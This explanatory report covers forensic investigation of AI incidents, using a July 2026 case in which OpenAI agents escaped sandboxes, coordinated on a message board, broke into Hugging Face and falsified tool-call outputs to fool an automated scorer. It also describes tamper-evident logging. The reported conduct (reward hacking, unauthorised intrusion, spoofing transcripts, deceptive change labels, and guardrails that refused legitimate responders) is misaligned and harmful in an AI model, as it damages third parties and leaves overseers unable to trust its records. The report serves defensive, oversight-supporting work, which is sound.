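# Investigating AI incidents when the AI system itself is under suspicion: evidence and independence

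## Why ordinary incident response assumes too much

Incident response is the work of detecting a problem in a computer system, stopping it, repairing the damage and finding out how it happened. Companies and governments have done this for decades, mostly against human intruders and malicious software. Investigators normally start from the logs, the files in which computers record what they did and when. In some AI incidents, investigators cannot assume the logs are reliable, because the AI system may have done the harm, produced much of the record of what it did, and been able to change that record afterwards.

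### The usual procedure

The standard American guide to incident response is Special Publication 800-61 from the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), a US government agency. Its third revision, *Incident Response Recommendations and Considerations for Cybersecurity Risk Management* (Nelson, Rekhi and colleagues, 2025), defines an incident as any event that, without legal authority, puts the secrecy, accuracy or availability of data or computer systems at risk. A breach of the law, of security policy or of acceptable-use rules also counts.

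The previous edition, from 2012, divided the work into four phases, which are still the easiest way to picture it. Preparation is everything an organisation does beforehand, such as writing policies, making backups and collecting logs. In detection and analysis, responders notice odd events, decide whether they amount to an incident and work out what happened. In containment, eradication and recovery, they stop the trouble spreading, remove malicious software, disable hijacked accounts, close the holes that let the attacker in and restore the machines from clean backups. Post-incident activity is the review at the end.

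The 2025 revision divides the same work into six Functions. Govern, Identify and Protect cover preparation, while Detect, Respond and Recover cover the response itself. Teams feed lessons back continuously instead of waiting for a final review. Nelson and colleagues explain the change by noting that incidents in 2012 were fairly rare and usually over within a day or two, whereas recovery now often takes weeks or months.

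The definition doesn't mention intent, or even a person. Yet in every example that Nelson and colleagues list beneath it, "an attacker" causes the incident, for example by flooding a service with traffic, stealing an administrator's credentials or deploying ransomware. The procedure assumes that the hostile party comes from outside, and that the organisation's own machines are both the target and a source of evidence. Responders collect evidence from the machines, expel the outsider and restore the machines to their previous state. These assumptions are sound for most incidents, but they fit badly when the machine in question is an AI agent.

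### Agents and the records they leave

A language model on its own takes in text and produces text. An agent is an AI model run in a loop with tools, so that it can also act on computers. The model writes a request to run a command or use a service, the surrounding software (the harness) carries out the request and returns the result, and the model reads the result and writes its next request. A tool call is one such request together with its result. Current models usually write out their reasoning before acting or answering, and this text is called the chain of thought. In *OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face*, Forlini (2026) likens it to thinking aloud. The transcript is the stored record of one agent run's inputs, reasoning, tool calls and outputs. Telemetry consists of the measurements and event records that a system sends out automatically while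 it runs, such as notices of logins and network connections.

A transcript mixes two kinds of evidence. The results of tool calls are closer to an ordinary machine log, while the chain of thought is more like a statement by a suspect. "Suspect system" is this report's usual name for the AI model or agent whose conduct or integrity an investigation is testing.

### The July 2026 incident

In July 2026, OpenAI was measuring how well its models could hack, using a test called ExploitGym. The agents ran on GPT-5.6 Sol, a public model, and on a research model that OpenAI never intended to release. From July 8, according to OpenAI's technical report, they exploited a flaw in an internal software service to escape their sandboxes (isolated virtual computers) and reach the internet. Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026), in *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration*,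 counted roughly 1,200 agents on an unsanctioned message board. About 700 of them joined an attack on Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets, and broke into its production systems between July 11 and July 13. Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026), published on July 16, described an intrusion driven "end to end" by an autonomous agent system. After a security alert on July 19, OpenAI found that its own agents were responsible, and it disclosed this publicly on July 21.

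### Three ways an AI system can be compromised

For an investigator, an AI system is compromised when its operators can no longer rely on it to act as they authorised, or on the records it could influence. Calling a system compromised implies nothing about its motives. Losey writes of the July attack in *When AI Agents Go Rogue, the Logs Become Evidence* that "no consciousness was required"; a strong reward signal, powerful tools, weak containment and persistence at machine speed were enough. Under NIST's definition, too, a breach of an acceptable-use policy is an incident whoever or whatever committed it. Investigators can therefore establish that an agent worked against its operators without settling questions about its mind.

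**An outsider diverts the system through its inputs.** Agents read web pages, emails and support tickets, which reach the model as text, much as its orders do. Prompt injection exploits this by hiding instructions in that material to divert the system from its task. PointGuard AI's *GhostJacking Turns Trusted Security Alerts Into Agent Commands* describes a case where the instructions arrive in a security alert containing text from outside. PointGuard AI sells protection against such attacks, so its account is better evidence that they are possible than that they are common.

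Ordinary incident response assumes that a hostile act will look unauthorised, because someone is using an account that is not theirs or running a program that does not belong. An AI agent diverted by injected instructions uses its own valid credentials and its usual software. Responders who search for malware may find none, because the cause is a paragraph of text in someone's inbox. If an alert includes that paragraph, the text can also reach any AI tool the responders use to read alerts.

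The text that diverts an agent can also come from another agent. On the July message board, agents sent one another requests and assignments, and Wijk and colleagues think some agents may have taken these as instructions. OpenAI concedes in its plain-language account, *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), that its agents "did not consistently distrust goals passed along by other agents".

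**Someone has altered the AI system's weights or standing instructions.** The weights are the numbers, set during training, that determine how a model responds. The standing instructions, or system prompt, are the text an operator places ahead of every task. A person with enough access could change the weights by training the model further on chosen examples, or edit the prompt.

Ordinary incident response assumes that responders can identify a clean backup, which is hard to do with an AI model. Nelson and colleagues tell responders to check backups for signs of compromise before restoring from them. With ordinary software, an engineer can compare two versions line by line. Comparing two sets of model weights shows that the numbers differ, but very little about how the difference affects the model's behavior. If the weights were altered during training, every later backup contains the alteration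 too.

Standing instructions are at least readable, and they matter more than their length suggests. After the incident, OpenAI built a test of how often a model attacks infrastructure while working on ExploitGym. It found that the rate could fall more than a hundredfold when the model ran with the harness and system prompt from OpenAI's public products. The experiments were preliminary, and because the harness and prompt changed together, they don't show how much the prompt did alone. But if the setup around an unchanged model can make that much difference, investigators need to know exactly which instructions were in force at the time, from a source other than the agent.

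**The system acts against its operators through its own reasoning.** The agent arrives at a course of action that its operators had ruled out, even though nobody has broken in or altered the developer's weights or the operator's instructions. The July attack was mainly of this kind. Many ExploitGym tasks were probably impossible, and the agents went looking for ways to cheat. OpenAI's review of earlier training found that cheating and probing of the surrounding infrastructure had become more common over the training runs behind the research model, and that training had sometimes rewarded them. The agents' chains of thought show some awareness of the limits they were crossing. While attacking Hugging Face, one wrote "This is arguably unauthorized" and, shortly afterwards, "Yet goal solution."

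This case breaks the usual assumption that there is an attacker to expel and a good state to return to. Restoring the original model would have brought the problem back, so by July 25 OpenAI had stopped all training and use of the research model and of models derived from it, and it moved the saved copies into restricted storage.

It also makes incidents harder to assign to a department. In its first public statement, OpenAI (2026) called the event "an unprecedented cyber incident". By September, the company wrote in *The Hugging Face incident and other third-party impact from misaligned models* that it had at first understood the event primarily as a security issue, but had since concluded that models resorting to misaligned strategies on hard tasks had driven it. According to the technical report, such behaviour does not always "fit neatly" into the usual safety or security categories.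 The classification affects the response because a security team looks for the vulnerability and closes it, which does not change the model's tendency to look for another.

The three routes can also combine. Some of the July agents seem to have started on their own, and others joined after reading the board. Investigators will seldom know at the outset which kind of compromise they have, so they have to handle the evidence in a way that keeps it reliable under any of them.

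### A hacked server and an AI agent

This problem is largely familiar to security professionals, since intruders have always doctored logs. Anyone with administrator rights on a server can usually edit its logs. Nelson and colleagues recommend constantly transferring logs to a small number of dedicated log servers to help responders correlate events from many sources. This also leaves a copy that an intruder on the original machine cannot reach without a further break-in. They also recommend monitoring the security tools themselves for tampering.

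In a hacked server, the attacker is separate from the machine. Once investigators have dated the break-in, they have some reason to trust the server's earlier logs, because the attacker was not yet there to tamper with them. When an AI agent has acted through its own reasoning, there is no break-in to date. The same model wrote the reasoning and chose the commands throughout the transcript, so investigators don't have the same reason to trust its earlier parts.

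The other difference is that an agent may reason about how its record will be read. In an ordinary breach, the hacker can do this but the server cannot. The July agents did it at length. Within hours of finding one another, they had worked out how to generate the answer to any of their tasks, but they expected the test's automated scorer to read their transcripts and disqualify answers obtained in the wrong way. They spent much of their later effort making the record look right, and about 7% of the transcripts that Wijk and colleagues examined contained falsified tool calls, all on a small scale. In Axios' *AI's agent containment problem is getting harder*, Cotra compares them to students who steal the answer key and then look for the surveillance footage so that they can replace it. OpenAI calls this kind of behavior metagaming, meaning that a model reasons explicitly about how its training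 or evaluation works in order to score better.

The agents were wrong about the scorer, since OpenAI's version never checked how they got their answers. In the cases Wijk and colleagues saw, the agents' written reasoning about altering transcripts always concerned the automated scorer, never human readers. The agents also showed no interest in disguising their chains of thought, which is largely why anyone can now describe the scheme. So the agents in July did not set out to fool an investigation, but they did treat their own record as something to manage, and an investigator cannot assume that the next agent will try to mislead only a scorer.

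### Three separations

Investigators first need out-of-band records, which are made and kept where the suspect system cannot write, change or delete them. Hugging Face, as quoted in Schneier's *More on the OpenAI Agent's Attack on Hugging Face* (2026), recovered about 17,600 attacker actions from the agent's logs on a sandbox it had used, then matched actions against its own platform logs. Agreement between the two sources is much stronger evidence than the agent's logs alone. But the agents had also gained administrator-level access to parts of Hugging Face's infrastructure, so a log is not necessarily out of the suspect system's reach just because another company owns it.

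Analysis tools need the same independence. Losey cites OpenAI's figure of more than seven billion logs, which is too much for anyone to read unaided. Investigators therefore use analysis agents, AI agents that read and classify evidence, and the choice of model affects how far the findings can be trusted. Wijk and colleagues relied on GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the two models in the attack. Cotra told Axios that the team did not think it had deceived them but had no way to confirm this. Hugging Face used GLM-5.2, an unrelated model whose weights anyone can download. According to SANS, a security training organisation, the leading commercial models had refused to help Hugging Face's responders because their guardrails could not distinguish responders from attackers. An organisation that wants an independent tool should choose and test one before an incident.

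The investigators should be independent of the developer. The developer knows the system best and usually holds the transcripts, but it has a reputation and a product to protect, and its own monitoring may have failed. Forlini points out that OpenAI did not learn of the breach until a week after it happened, and by then the victim had already published.

Nobody in July had all three separations. Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt came from outside OpenAI, but they relied on records OpenAI supplied and a model OpenAI had made. Hugging Face had its own logs, an unrelated model and no reason to protect the agents' developer, but it could not see the other side of the incident. It did not know whose agents they were when it reported the intrusion to law enforcement, according to The Record's *OpenAI models behind breach of Hugging Face systems, companies say*.

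## Sorting the evidence by what the system could have altered

The July attack left few detailed records that the agents clearly could not have altered. Investigators will often face this problem, so before relying on any record they need to work out how much the suspect system could have influenced it.

*AI Forensics Across White-, Grey-, and Black-Box Access* (Dehghantanha and Homayoun, 2026) lists the evidence that may be available after an AI incident, including training data, model weights, prompts, server logs, tool-call records and the short-lived contents of a chip's memory. It sorts this evidence by what the investigator can access. A developer holds the weights, a company using someone else's model usually holds only logs and prompts, and an outside regulator may start with only the system's inputs and outputs. When the AI system is itself under suspicion, investigators also need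 to sort the evidence by what the system could have altered.

### Four questions for every record

Investigators should first establish what writes the record. *Toward Securing AI Agents Like Operating Systems* (Pirch, Horlboge and colleagues, 2026) describes how the software around the model compiles the transcript, adding the model's output and the result of each tool call to a running list. The model can therefore put a false statement in the transcript just by writing it, but it would have to interfere with other software to falsify a tool result.

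That protection does little if the agent can reach the other software, so investigators also need to establish where the record is kept. Pirch and colleagues tested four widely used open-source agents (OpenClaw, IronClaw, Nanobot and NemoClaw) and found that all four control file access at the same privilege level as they process input. Anything that takes over the input processing therefore has the same privileges as the software guarding the files. Some agents of this type can also rewrite their own code. If such an agent has been running on someone's own computer, investigators should assume it could have changed the logs there until they have shown otherwise.

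The next question is who could change the record, and from when. An AI system that takes control of the software that writes the record can insert false entries, but only from then on. If it can edit the record where it is stored, it can also change any entry already there. When an agent gains administrator access to that storage on a Monday, entries from the previous Friday are therefore in doubt too.

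Investigators should consider what evidence people could have altered, as well as what the agent could have altered. Dehghantanha and Homayoun point out that a model's provider may update or retire the model between the incident and the investigation, which can change the evidence even if nobody intends to deceive.

Finally, investigators need to know when a copy was stored where the suspect system couldn't alter it. A copy made before the system could edit the store preserves the entries as they were at that time. A later copy shows only what the store held when it was copied, unless the log has built-in protection, such as entries chained together by hashes. Dehghantanha and Homayoun imagine a financial advisory firm whose AI assistant begins steering clients toward a fraudulent product. One possible cause is a corrupted entry in the document collection the assistant searches before it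 answers. The firm can copy that collection once it notices the problem, but documents are added and removed over time, so the copy won't establish what the assistant found there three weeks earlier.

### From weakest to strongest

The answers produce a rough ranking. In the table, a container is the closed-off software environment in which an agent runs its commands.

| Record | Who writes it | What the suspect system needs in order to falsify it | Weakness even when genuine |
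|---|---|---|---|
| The system's own account: reasoning, answers, summaries, descriptions of its work | The suspect system | Nothing beyond writing something untrue | Can be mistaken without being dishonest |
| Log files inside its container | Software running beside the agent | Permission to edit files, which agents often have | May vanish when the container restarts |
| Transcripts captured by surrounding software | The harness | Control of the software that carries out tool calls, or of the storage behind it | Says little about programs the agent leaves running in the background |
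| Network and cloud audit records | Network equipment and the cloud provider's systems | Administrator rights over the network, the cloud account or the monitoring tools | Shows that a connection or login took place, seldom why |
| Other organisations' records | Systems that outsiders run | A separate break-in | Covers only the suspect's dealings with that organisation |

Records toward the bottom of the table are harder to falsify but less informative about why the system acted. The July investigation needed records from both ends. An alert about unusual identity-related activity in OpenAI's cloud systems started the company's response on July 19, but investigators needed the agents' transcripts to learn what the agents were after. Even the weakest kind of record can be useful when it contains an admission, since an agent trying to look innocent has little reason to write down that it is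 cheating.

Even genuine audit records can fail to show who acted. According to OpenAI's technical report, many of its research agents shared one credential until early July for an internal software service where they had been leaving one another messages since May. The credential alone could not have distinguished those agents in the service's logs.

Many records mix what the AI system wrote with what other systems recorded, so investigators have to rank the parts separately. Wijk and colleagues describe an agent that used stolen credentials to propose a malicious change to a private Hugging Face code repository, labelling the change as temporary network diagnostics. Hugging Face's records are good evidence that someone submitted the change, and when. The label is the agent's own account, so it belongs in the top row of the table regardless of whose server stores it. The analysis agent that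 summarised this episode for Wijk and colleagues did not make clear that the behaviour was malicious and deceptive.

Similarly, moving a record to a more trustworthy party doesn't make it stronger evidence. The sandbox logs behind Hugging Face's reconstruction, which Schneier quotes, were weak evidence at first and became stronger because they matched the company's own platform logs.

Investigators also need to date Hugging Face's own logs. According to OpenAI's timeline, the agents ran their first command on a Hugging Face production server at 16:07 UTC on July 11. They had full control of at least one production machine before midnight, and administrator-level access across several clusters of machines within 13 hours of that first command. Records that left those machines before that afternoon are strong evidence. For records that stayed on them afterwards, investigators would have to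 check which systems the agents controlled and when.

### Falsified entries in the July transcripts

The roughly 1,300 transcripts that Wijk and colleagues studied belong in the middle row and illustrate why it ranks there. At least 96 of them contained falsified tool calls, meaning the transcript showed a command the computer had not run or an output the command had not produced.

At least 20% of the agents in the dataset expressed clear interest in tampering with their transcripts. Wijk and colleagues think the true figure is higher, because the AI classifier that produced this one used a narrow definition of tampering. An earlier estimate used looser criteria that also counted some other ways of tampering with the scorer, and came to about 50%.

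The agents were trying to convince the automated scorer that they had solved their tasks legitimately, so an entry in which an agent appears to solve its test task is more suspect than one in which it attacks Hugging Face. The agents had no comparable reason to disguise the attack from a scorer, but they often reasoned about getting past automated security checks, at both companies. Reasoning about deceiving people was rare and weak in the transcripts, though Wijk and colleagues say their searches could have missed a few stronger cases.

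Many agents began with the log files inside their own containers, which they could edit or delete and commonly did. This did not affect the transcripts that Wijk and colleagues later read, because a different mechanism had captured those. The agents usually suspected this. One observed that it could modify the automatic log but that this was "Not source of truth." Others deleted entries anyway in case it helped.

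Interfering with the tool calls themselves worked better. On the afternoon of July 9, an agent announced on the message board that it had added false text to the output of a command, and by the end of the day at least 30 agents had done something similar. Early on July 11, agents found a way to suppress the real output as well. By about 08:30 that morning, an agent could make the transcript show one command while the computer ran another. The most capable version of the technique was therefore already in circulation that afternoon, when the agents carried out the main part of the attack by taking control of Hugging Face's servers.

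Wijk and colleagues could recognise the falsified calls because the recorded output could not have come from the recorded command. In one transcript, an agent appears to tell the computer to print "REAL" and then wait. The recorded output is "SPOOFTEST", and it came back immediately. In another test, the recorded command should have created a file, but no file appeared. The agents often celebrated the result in their reasoning next to these entries.

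All the cases that Wijk and colleagues found were small tests like these. The outputs were obviously wrong because an agent checking whether its method works needs an output it can't mistake for the real one. An agent trying to fool a reader would choose a plausible output, and comparing the command with that output would reveal nothing. Looking for lasting effects, such as the missing file, would still help if investigators had a copy of the machine from the time.

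An agent had to prepare for the method with steps that appear in its transcript, and it could not use the method to receive output that the transcript lacked. Investigators who find these steps can trust the earlier part of the transcript as far as this method is concerned, but should doubt the tool calls that follow.

OpenAI's technical report says that none of the attempts the company observed affected the logs that its graders or monitors ultimately see. Yet Wijk and colleagues found the false outputs in transcripts that OpenAI had supplied. The two reports may be describing different copies or different runs. Neither addresses the discrepancy, because they came out on the same day and Wijk and colleagues had not seen OpenAI's report beforehand. Until someone explains it, Wijk and colleagues' specific finding, which they support with examples, deserves more weight than OpenAI's general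 assurance.

### What the search could have missed

The figure of 96 is a minimum even for crude tests. Wijk and colleagues had AI agents read the transcripts and flag suspicious passages, but their first search, for deception, missed the falsified tool calls. They learned of the falsification only during their third visit to OpenAI, in mid-August, and then searched specifically for tampering. That search also missed cases, including one by the agent that had founded the message board, whose test they had examined in detail. They think this was mainly because much of the falsification took place in background programs, which the classifier was poor at following. Many transcripts were also missing small stretches of activity.

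A search that could miss an agent openly testing the method could certainly miss one using it carefully. Wijk and colleagues concede that sufficiently ambitious tampering might leave nothing in a transcript to detect. They reply that the tests they saw fall far short of tampering that removes all evidence of itself. If agents had been progressing from one to the other, they argue, some cases of intermediate severity should have turned up, and none did. They also saw no messages on the board announcing such a success, although they didn't look thoroughly.

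This argument is reasonable for these particular agents, because a secret leap from crude tests to perfect concealment would not fit how they behaved. They developed their methods openly and in small steps, and shared each improvement. Experimenting was also dangerous for them, as several seem to have crashed their own runs or lost the ability to use tools.

But the argument depends on the intermediate cases being visible, and they might not have been at the point of submission. An agent planning to stage a legitimate-looking solution had little reason to do so until it was ready to submit its answer. Many of the most important agents stopped abruptly at about 01:30 on July 12, probably before submitting anything, and some transcripts lack their endings. Wijk and colleagues say they did not carefully investigate which cheating tactics agents used when they had to submit. Large-scale falsification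 of the Hugging Face attack still looks unlikely, but it is quite possible that agents faked a few solutions to test tasks.

Many agents wanted to change old transcript entries, because falsifying later tool calls could not remove the evidence that they had already seen the answer by illegitimate means. Wijk and colleagues found many attempts to do this up to July 13, but no successes. Some agents hoped to trigger a restart of their container, which would have wiped the latest part of the transcript. A successful restart would have erased its own traces, but the agents had failed to trigger restarts so often that Wijk and colleagues are fairly confident none succeeded in that period.

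Wijk and colleagues are less sure about the following days. Between July 13 and July 19, agents broke into more of OpenAI's infrastructure, which could have given the agents new ways to edit stored transcripts. Wijk and colleagues had no transcripts of those break-ins. They also don't say when the agents lost any ability to alter the transcripts they did have, so the fourth question has no public answer for the most important evidence in the case.

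### The copy of the message board

The date of the message board copy is public. OpenAI told Wijk and colleagues that it took the copy on July 20. The part they worked with held about 1.2 million entries, mostly file fragments. They identified about 63,000 messages and 6,000 files from these entries.

The agents wrote the entries themselves, under names they had chosen, and nothing stopped one agent from posting under another's name. On July 13, after one agent admitted to accidentally impersonating another, some agents began signing their messages cryptographically. By the end of that day, 19 agents had signed 429 messages. These are the best-protected entries on the board, because any later change to a signed message would make its signature fail. Someone in control of the whole board could still have deleted them or replaced the keys readers used to check signatures.

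Ordinary agents sometimes tried to edit or delete entries, and Wijk and colleagues never saw one succeed. However, they note that by July 19, the day before OpenAI made its copy, agents had administrator permissions on the machines running the board, which probably made editing or deleting messages feasible. They think material changes are unlikely but can't rule them out.

The exposure began earlier. According to OpenAI's timeline, agents created working administrator credentials for the rebuilt service at 08:46 UTC on July 13 and used them half an hour later to list its users and permissions. Wijk and colleagues also mention these credentials, but are not sure how the agents used them, if at all. On July 19, agents running on a different internal model found key material left over from the earlier break-in and used it to make themselves administrators again. Because the service still accepted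 that material, agents in effect had the opportunity, over almost seven days, to alter any message on the board back to July 8.

The agents probably changed little on the board. They expected a scorer to read their transcripts, not the board, and they relied on the board as a shared memory, so deleting messages would have hurt their own work. The copy is also full of incriminating material, including stolen credentials and plans for the attack, which rules out a thorough clean-up. The agents could still have made a few selective edits.

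Comparing the board with the transcripts could reduce the doubt, because if an agent wrote a message that is missing from the copy, somebody might have deleted it. Wijk and colleagues built a list of messages from the transcripts for another purpose. It contained about 110,000 apparently distinct messages, well above the number in the copy. They attribute the surplus to duplicates and, more often, to messages that agents tried and failed to post. That is probably right, but a deleted message would look much the same in such a list as one that failed to post. Telling them apart would require checking whether the service had accepted each post. A copy of the board from before 08:46 on July 13 would have settled the matter far more simply.

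The same dating applies to OpenAI's security monitoring, which would normally rank near the bottom of the table. At 14:43 UTC on July 19, agents used stolen access to read 956 stored secrets, including credentials belonging to the company's monitoring tool. OpenAI does not report that they altered any monitoring records. The alert that exposed the agents had already gone off at 12:03, so the theft gives no reason to doubt it. For monitoring records from later that afternoon, investigators would need to find out what someone could do with those credentials.

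## Keeping logs that a compromised system cannot quietly rewrite

Several questions about the July records remain open because investigators had no early copy that was kept out of the agents' reach. An organisation has to arrange for such copies before an incident. Most of the techniques for this are old, and their inventors designed them to deal with hacked servers and dishonest record-keepers, not AI agents.

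### Sending entries away

The simplest protection is to send each entry immediately to a collector, a separate machine like the dedicated log servers that Nelson and colleagues recommend. Schneier and Kelsey (1998) observe in *Cryptographic Support for Secure Logs on Untrusted Machines* that their own, more elaborate method is unnecessary when there is a fast, reliable and constant connection to a trusted collector. Agents in data centres nearly always have such a connection, so sending entries to a collector should be the default. The collector should accept new entries but refuse edits and deletions, and no agent should be able to obtain credentials for it.

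Write-once storage protects the collector's copy even if an intruder gets in. Schneier and Kelsey list writable CDs and paper printouts, and mention that Cliff Stoll once attached a printer to a networked computer for this purpose. Cloud providers now offer object-locked storage, which blocks changes and deletions until a set date. Cryptography can reveal a deletion but can't prevent one, so a physical or administrative barrier of this kind is essential.

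Connections fail, though, and an organisation may want to rewrite its own collector's records. Cryptographic methods help outsiders detect changes to a log that someone else keeps.

### Hash chains

A cryptographic hash function turns any piece of data into a short fingerprint, which is 32 bytes long in the widely used SHA-256. Changing one character produces a completely different fingerprint, and nobody knows a practical way to find other data with the same one. In a hash chain, each fingerprint also covers the one before it:

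`h_j = H(h_(j-1) || e_j)`

Here e_j is the jth entry, H is the hash function and || means joining two pieces of data end to end. Editing entry 500 changes its fingerprint and every later one. Deleting an entry from the middle or swapping two entries breaks the chain in the same way.

A chain of fingerprints on its own reveals an edit only if the editor doesn't recompute the later fingerprints. Anyone who controls the whole file can edit entry 500 and then recompute all of them. *aiAuthZ* (2026), a design for a server that authorises agents' tool calls, keeps its decisions in such a chain. It can detect a rewrite of the entire log only if the operator has stored the latest fingerprint somewhere else.

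### Keys that the machine destroys

Schneier and Kelsey's method protects earlier entries even when nobody has copied them yet. The logging machine and a trusted machine start with a shared secret, A_0. For the jth entry, the logging machine takes these steps:

1. It derives an encryption key from the current secret and the entry's type, `K_j = H("Encryption Key", W_j, A_j)`, and encrypts the data with it to produce C_j.
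2. It extends a hash chain over the encrypted data: `Y_j = H(Y_(j-1), C_j, W_j)`.
3. It seals the chain with a message authentication code, a short tag that only a holder of the secret can compute: `Z_j = MAC(A_j, Y_j)`.
4. It replaces the secret with a hash of itself, `A_(j+1) = H("Increment Hash", A_j)`, and destroys the old one.

If an agent takes over the machine just after entry 5,000, it finds A_5001. To alter entry 4,990 it would need A_4990, which it can't compute from A_5001 because the hash function can't be reversed. The trusted machine kept A_0, so it can recompute every secret in turn and check every seal. The agent can still delete entries, but it can't seal replacements for them. It also can't cut the log short and pretend that logging ended normally, because an earlier closing entry would need a secret that has been destroyed.

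The method works only if the machine erases its old secrets. A backup containing A_4990 would expose entry 4,990 and everything after it.

The protection lasts until the agent gains control of the logging machine, regardless of when its misconduct began. This helps when the agent acted on its own reasoning and there was no break-in for investigators to put a date on. But an agent that had administrator rights on that machine from the start could have copied A_0, and the seals would then be no evidence that the log is intact.

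### Merkle trees

A long hash chain is slow to check because the verifier has to work through the links one by one. *Efficient Data Structures for Tamper-Evident Logging* (Crosby and Wallach, 2009) estimates that a chain might need 800 MB of data to prove that one event belongs to a log of 80 million. The paper's prototype needed 3 KB because it arranged the hashes in a Merkle tree.

To build the tree, a computer fingerprints each entry, then each pair of fingerprints, then each pair of those, until only one fingerprint remains. This last one is the root. Laurie, Messeri and Stradling, in *Certificate Transparency Version 2.0*, define it with two rules:

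`MTH({d}) = H(0x00 || d)` for a single entry d

`MTH(D) = H(0x01 || MTH(left part) || MTH(right part))` for a longer list D

The number of entries in the left part is the largest power of two smaller than the total number of entries. The prefixes 0x00 and 0x01 prevent anyone from passing off a pair of fingerprints as an entry.

In a log of seven entries, d0 to d6, the operator can prove that d3 is included by supplying three fingerprints: one for d2, one for d0 and d1 together, and one for d4 to d6 together. The verifier fingerprints d3 and combines the result with each of these in turn. If the final result matches a root that the verifier already trusts, d3 was in the log when the operator computed that root.

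Doubling the size of the log adds only one hash to this inclusion proof. For one million entries, the proof needs 20 hashes, because 2^20 is slightly more than a million. At 32 bytes each, the hashes take up 640 bytes.

A consistency proof shows that a later version of the log only added entries to an earlier one. Someone who noted the root when the example log had four entries needs only one more hash, covering d4 to d6, to confirm that the seven-entry log begins with the same four. For a log of n entries, the maximum number of hashes in a proof is log2(n), rounded up, plus one, so a log of a million entries needs at most 21 hashes, or 672 bytes.

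Schneier and Kelsey assume that the logging machine can be trusted until someone takes it over. Crosby and Wallach assume that whoever keeps the log may be dishonest from the start, so their method also covers an AI developer that might alter the log to protect its reputation. The method requires regular checks by outsiders: "If the log is never examined, then tampering cannot be detected." Everyone who submits an entry must immediately pass the resulting root hash to auditors, at least one of whom must be incorruptible.

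The best-known use of such trees is Certificate Transparency, a system of public logs for the certificates that websites use to prove their identity. *Right to History* (2026) reports that the system now protects billions of certificates, and proposes the same kind of log for AI agents' actions. Laurie and colleagues warn that a dishonest operator could show different trees to different people. Outside witnesses can prevent this by comparing each new root with earlier ones before they sign it. The *tlog cosignature* specification lets readers require signatures from several witnesses before they trust a proof. A draft circulated by the IETF (2026), the main standards body for the internet, applies this arrangement to logs that an operator keeps for itself, with a separate party as the witness.

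### Publishing fingerprints

A root protects the log only if someone outside the suspect system's reach has a copy. Suppose a log grows by 50 entries a second and the recorder sends its root to an outside party every minute, so each root covers 50 × 60 = 3,000 new entries. An agent that takes over the log just before the next root is due can rewrite up to about 3,000 existing entries unnoticed. If it changes anything older, the log will no longer match a root that the outside party holds. Schneier and Kelsey's destroyed secrets would also let a verifier who holds A_0 detect changes to most of those 3,000 entries. Neither method protects what the recorder writes after the takeover.

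Bindschaedler, Botha and Siebenbrunner (2026), in *Agent Flight Recorder*, put a price on publishing more often. Their system groups entries into batches, computes a Merkle root M_t for each batch, and links it to the previous one:

`R_t = H(M_t || R_(t-1))`

It then publishes R_t on a public blockchain, a ledger that many independent computers maintain. The reported cost is $2.30 per 100,000 entries in batches of 100, or about a quarter of a cent per publication. At that rate, publishing once a minute would cost about $3.30 a day for the log in the example. Publishing every 100 entries, or every two seconds, would cost about $99 a day and shrink the exposed stretch from 3,000 entries to 100.

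Most organisations don't need a blockchain to make their logs tamper-evident. Bindschaedler and colleagues consider hash chains with write-once storage sufficient for internal audits, and suggest a transparency log or a timestamping service when both sides have agreed on an auditor in advance. They see a case for a public blockchain when the parties haven't agreed on anyone to trust. That could easily happen after an AI incident, since an agent can harm a company that has never dealt with its developer. Even then, a developer that sent the root hashes of its logs to several outside auditors would get much of the same benefit.

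A published root lets investigators check any surviving copy of a log, but it can't restore a deleted one, so someone also has to store the entries.

### Where to put the recorder

All these methods show that an entry has not changed since the recorder wrote it, but not that the entry was true or that the recorder wrote down everything that happened. If OpenAI had chained and published its July transcripts, the falsified tool calls would have gone into the chain along with the real ones. Kelsey warned in a 2006 mailing-list message, quoted in Travis H.'s *Interesting bit of a quote* (2006), that such logs "only work if the logging machine is honest when the logs are written".

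The recorder has to sit outside the agent and observe its actions directly. Pirch and colleagues found that most agents instead keep a simple log file that malicious add-ons can overwrite. In their tests, log tampering succeeded against OpenClaw, IronClaw and NemoClaw, and failed only against Nanobot.

*Auditable Claims about AI Agents* (Zhao, 2026) illustrates better log placement with an invented case. A firm claims that a person approves every external email its agent sends. For one message, the agent's log shows a confirmation in the chat window. The mail gateway, which every external email has to pass through, logs the delivery and computes its own fingerprint of the attachment. But the server that issues permissions has no record of an approval for that message. If that server's log is complete, the firm's claim is false, and investigators can establish this without trusting the agent's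 log.

For actions on a computer, the recorder can run in the kernel, the core of the operating system. Pirch and colleagues used a Linux facility called eBPF to observe events such as file writes from the kernel and judge whether their attacks had worked. They had to extend the monitor to every program the agent started, because a monitor attached only to the main process can miss the others. This wider coverage would have mattered in July, when much of the falsification took place in background programs. A kernel monitor still shares a machine with the agent, so it needs to send its records to another machine quickly in case the agent gains full control.

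### HANSARD

A kernel monitor can record that an agent deleted a file, but it can't identify the sentence in an email that led the agent to do it. Sardianos, Pla and colleagues (2026), in *HANSARD*, propose recorders, which they call witnesses, at five points where such influence passes:

- calls to the model
- calls to tools
- messages between agents
- writes to memory
- delegation of tasks

The witnesses are not agents, and the text they record cannot steer them. They keep their signing keys in a protected part of the processor. Each witness numbers the events on its channel, links them in a hash chain, and continuously publishes roots to an outside log.

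The numbering is meant to expose omissions as well as edits. If the tool-call record skips from entry 41 to 43, the logging system can raise an alarm about the missing entry as soon as 43 arrives. This works only on channels that have a witness. A witness on the official message channel would have recorded nothing from the July agents' message board, although one on tool calls might have recorded the commands that posted to it.

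Sardianos and colleagues therefore want the operator to sign and publish a "readiness profile" before the system starts. The profile lists the channels that have witnesses and the known channels that don't. Investigators can then tell evidence that never existed from evidence that has gone missing.

A witness could itself be corrupt and leave out an event before numbering it. Sardianos and colleagues accept that no organisation can solve this alone. In their design, each organisation involved publishes the roots of its own log, so that a false account in one log is likely to conflict with another.

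The design also limits what investigators may conclude. They may only form hypotheses if they have no sealed records, and may describe what the system recorded if they have sealed records from one witness. To claim that an action caused the harm, they must rerun the incident without that action, which requires the exact model version, random settings and every tool response. To name a responsible person or organisation, they also need independent witnesses elsewhere.

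These limits would discourage overconfident accusations, but the first is too strict. Under it, even Hugging Face's match between the agents' sandbox logs and its own platform logs would count only as a hypothesis, unless someone had sealed the logs beforehand.

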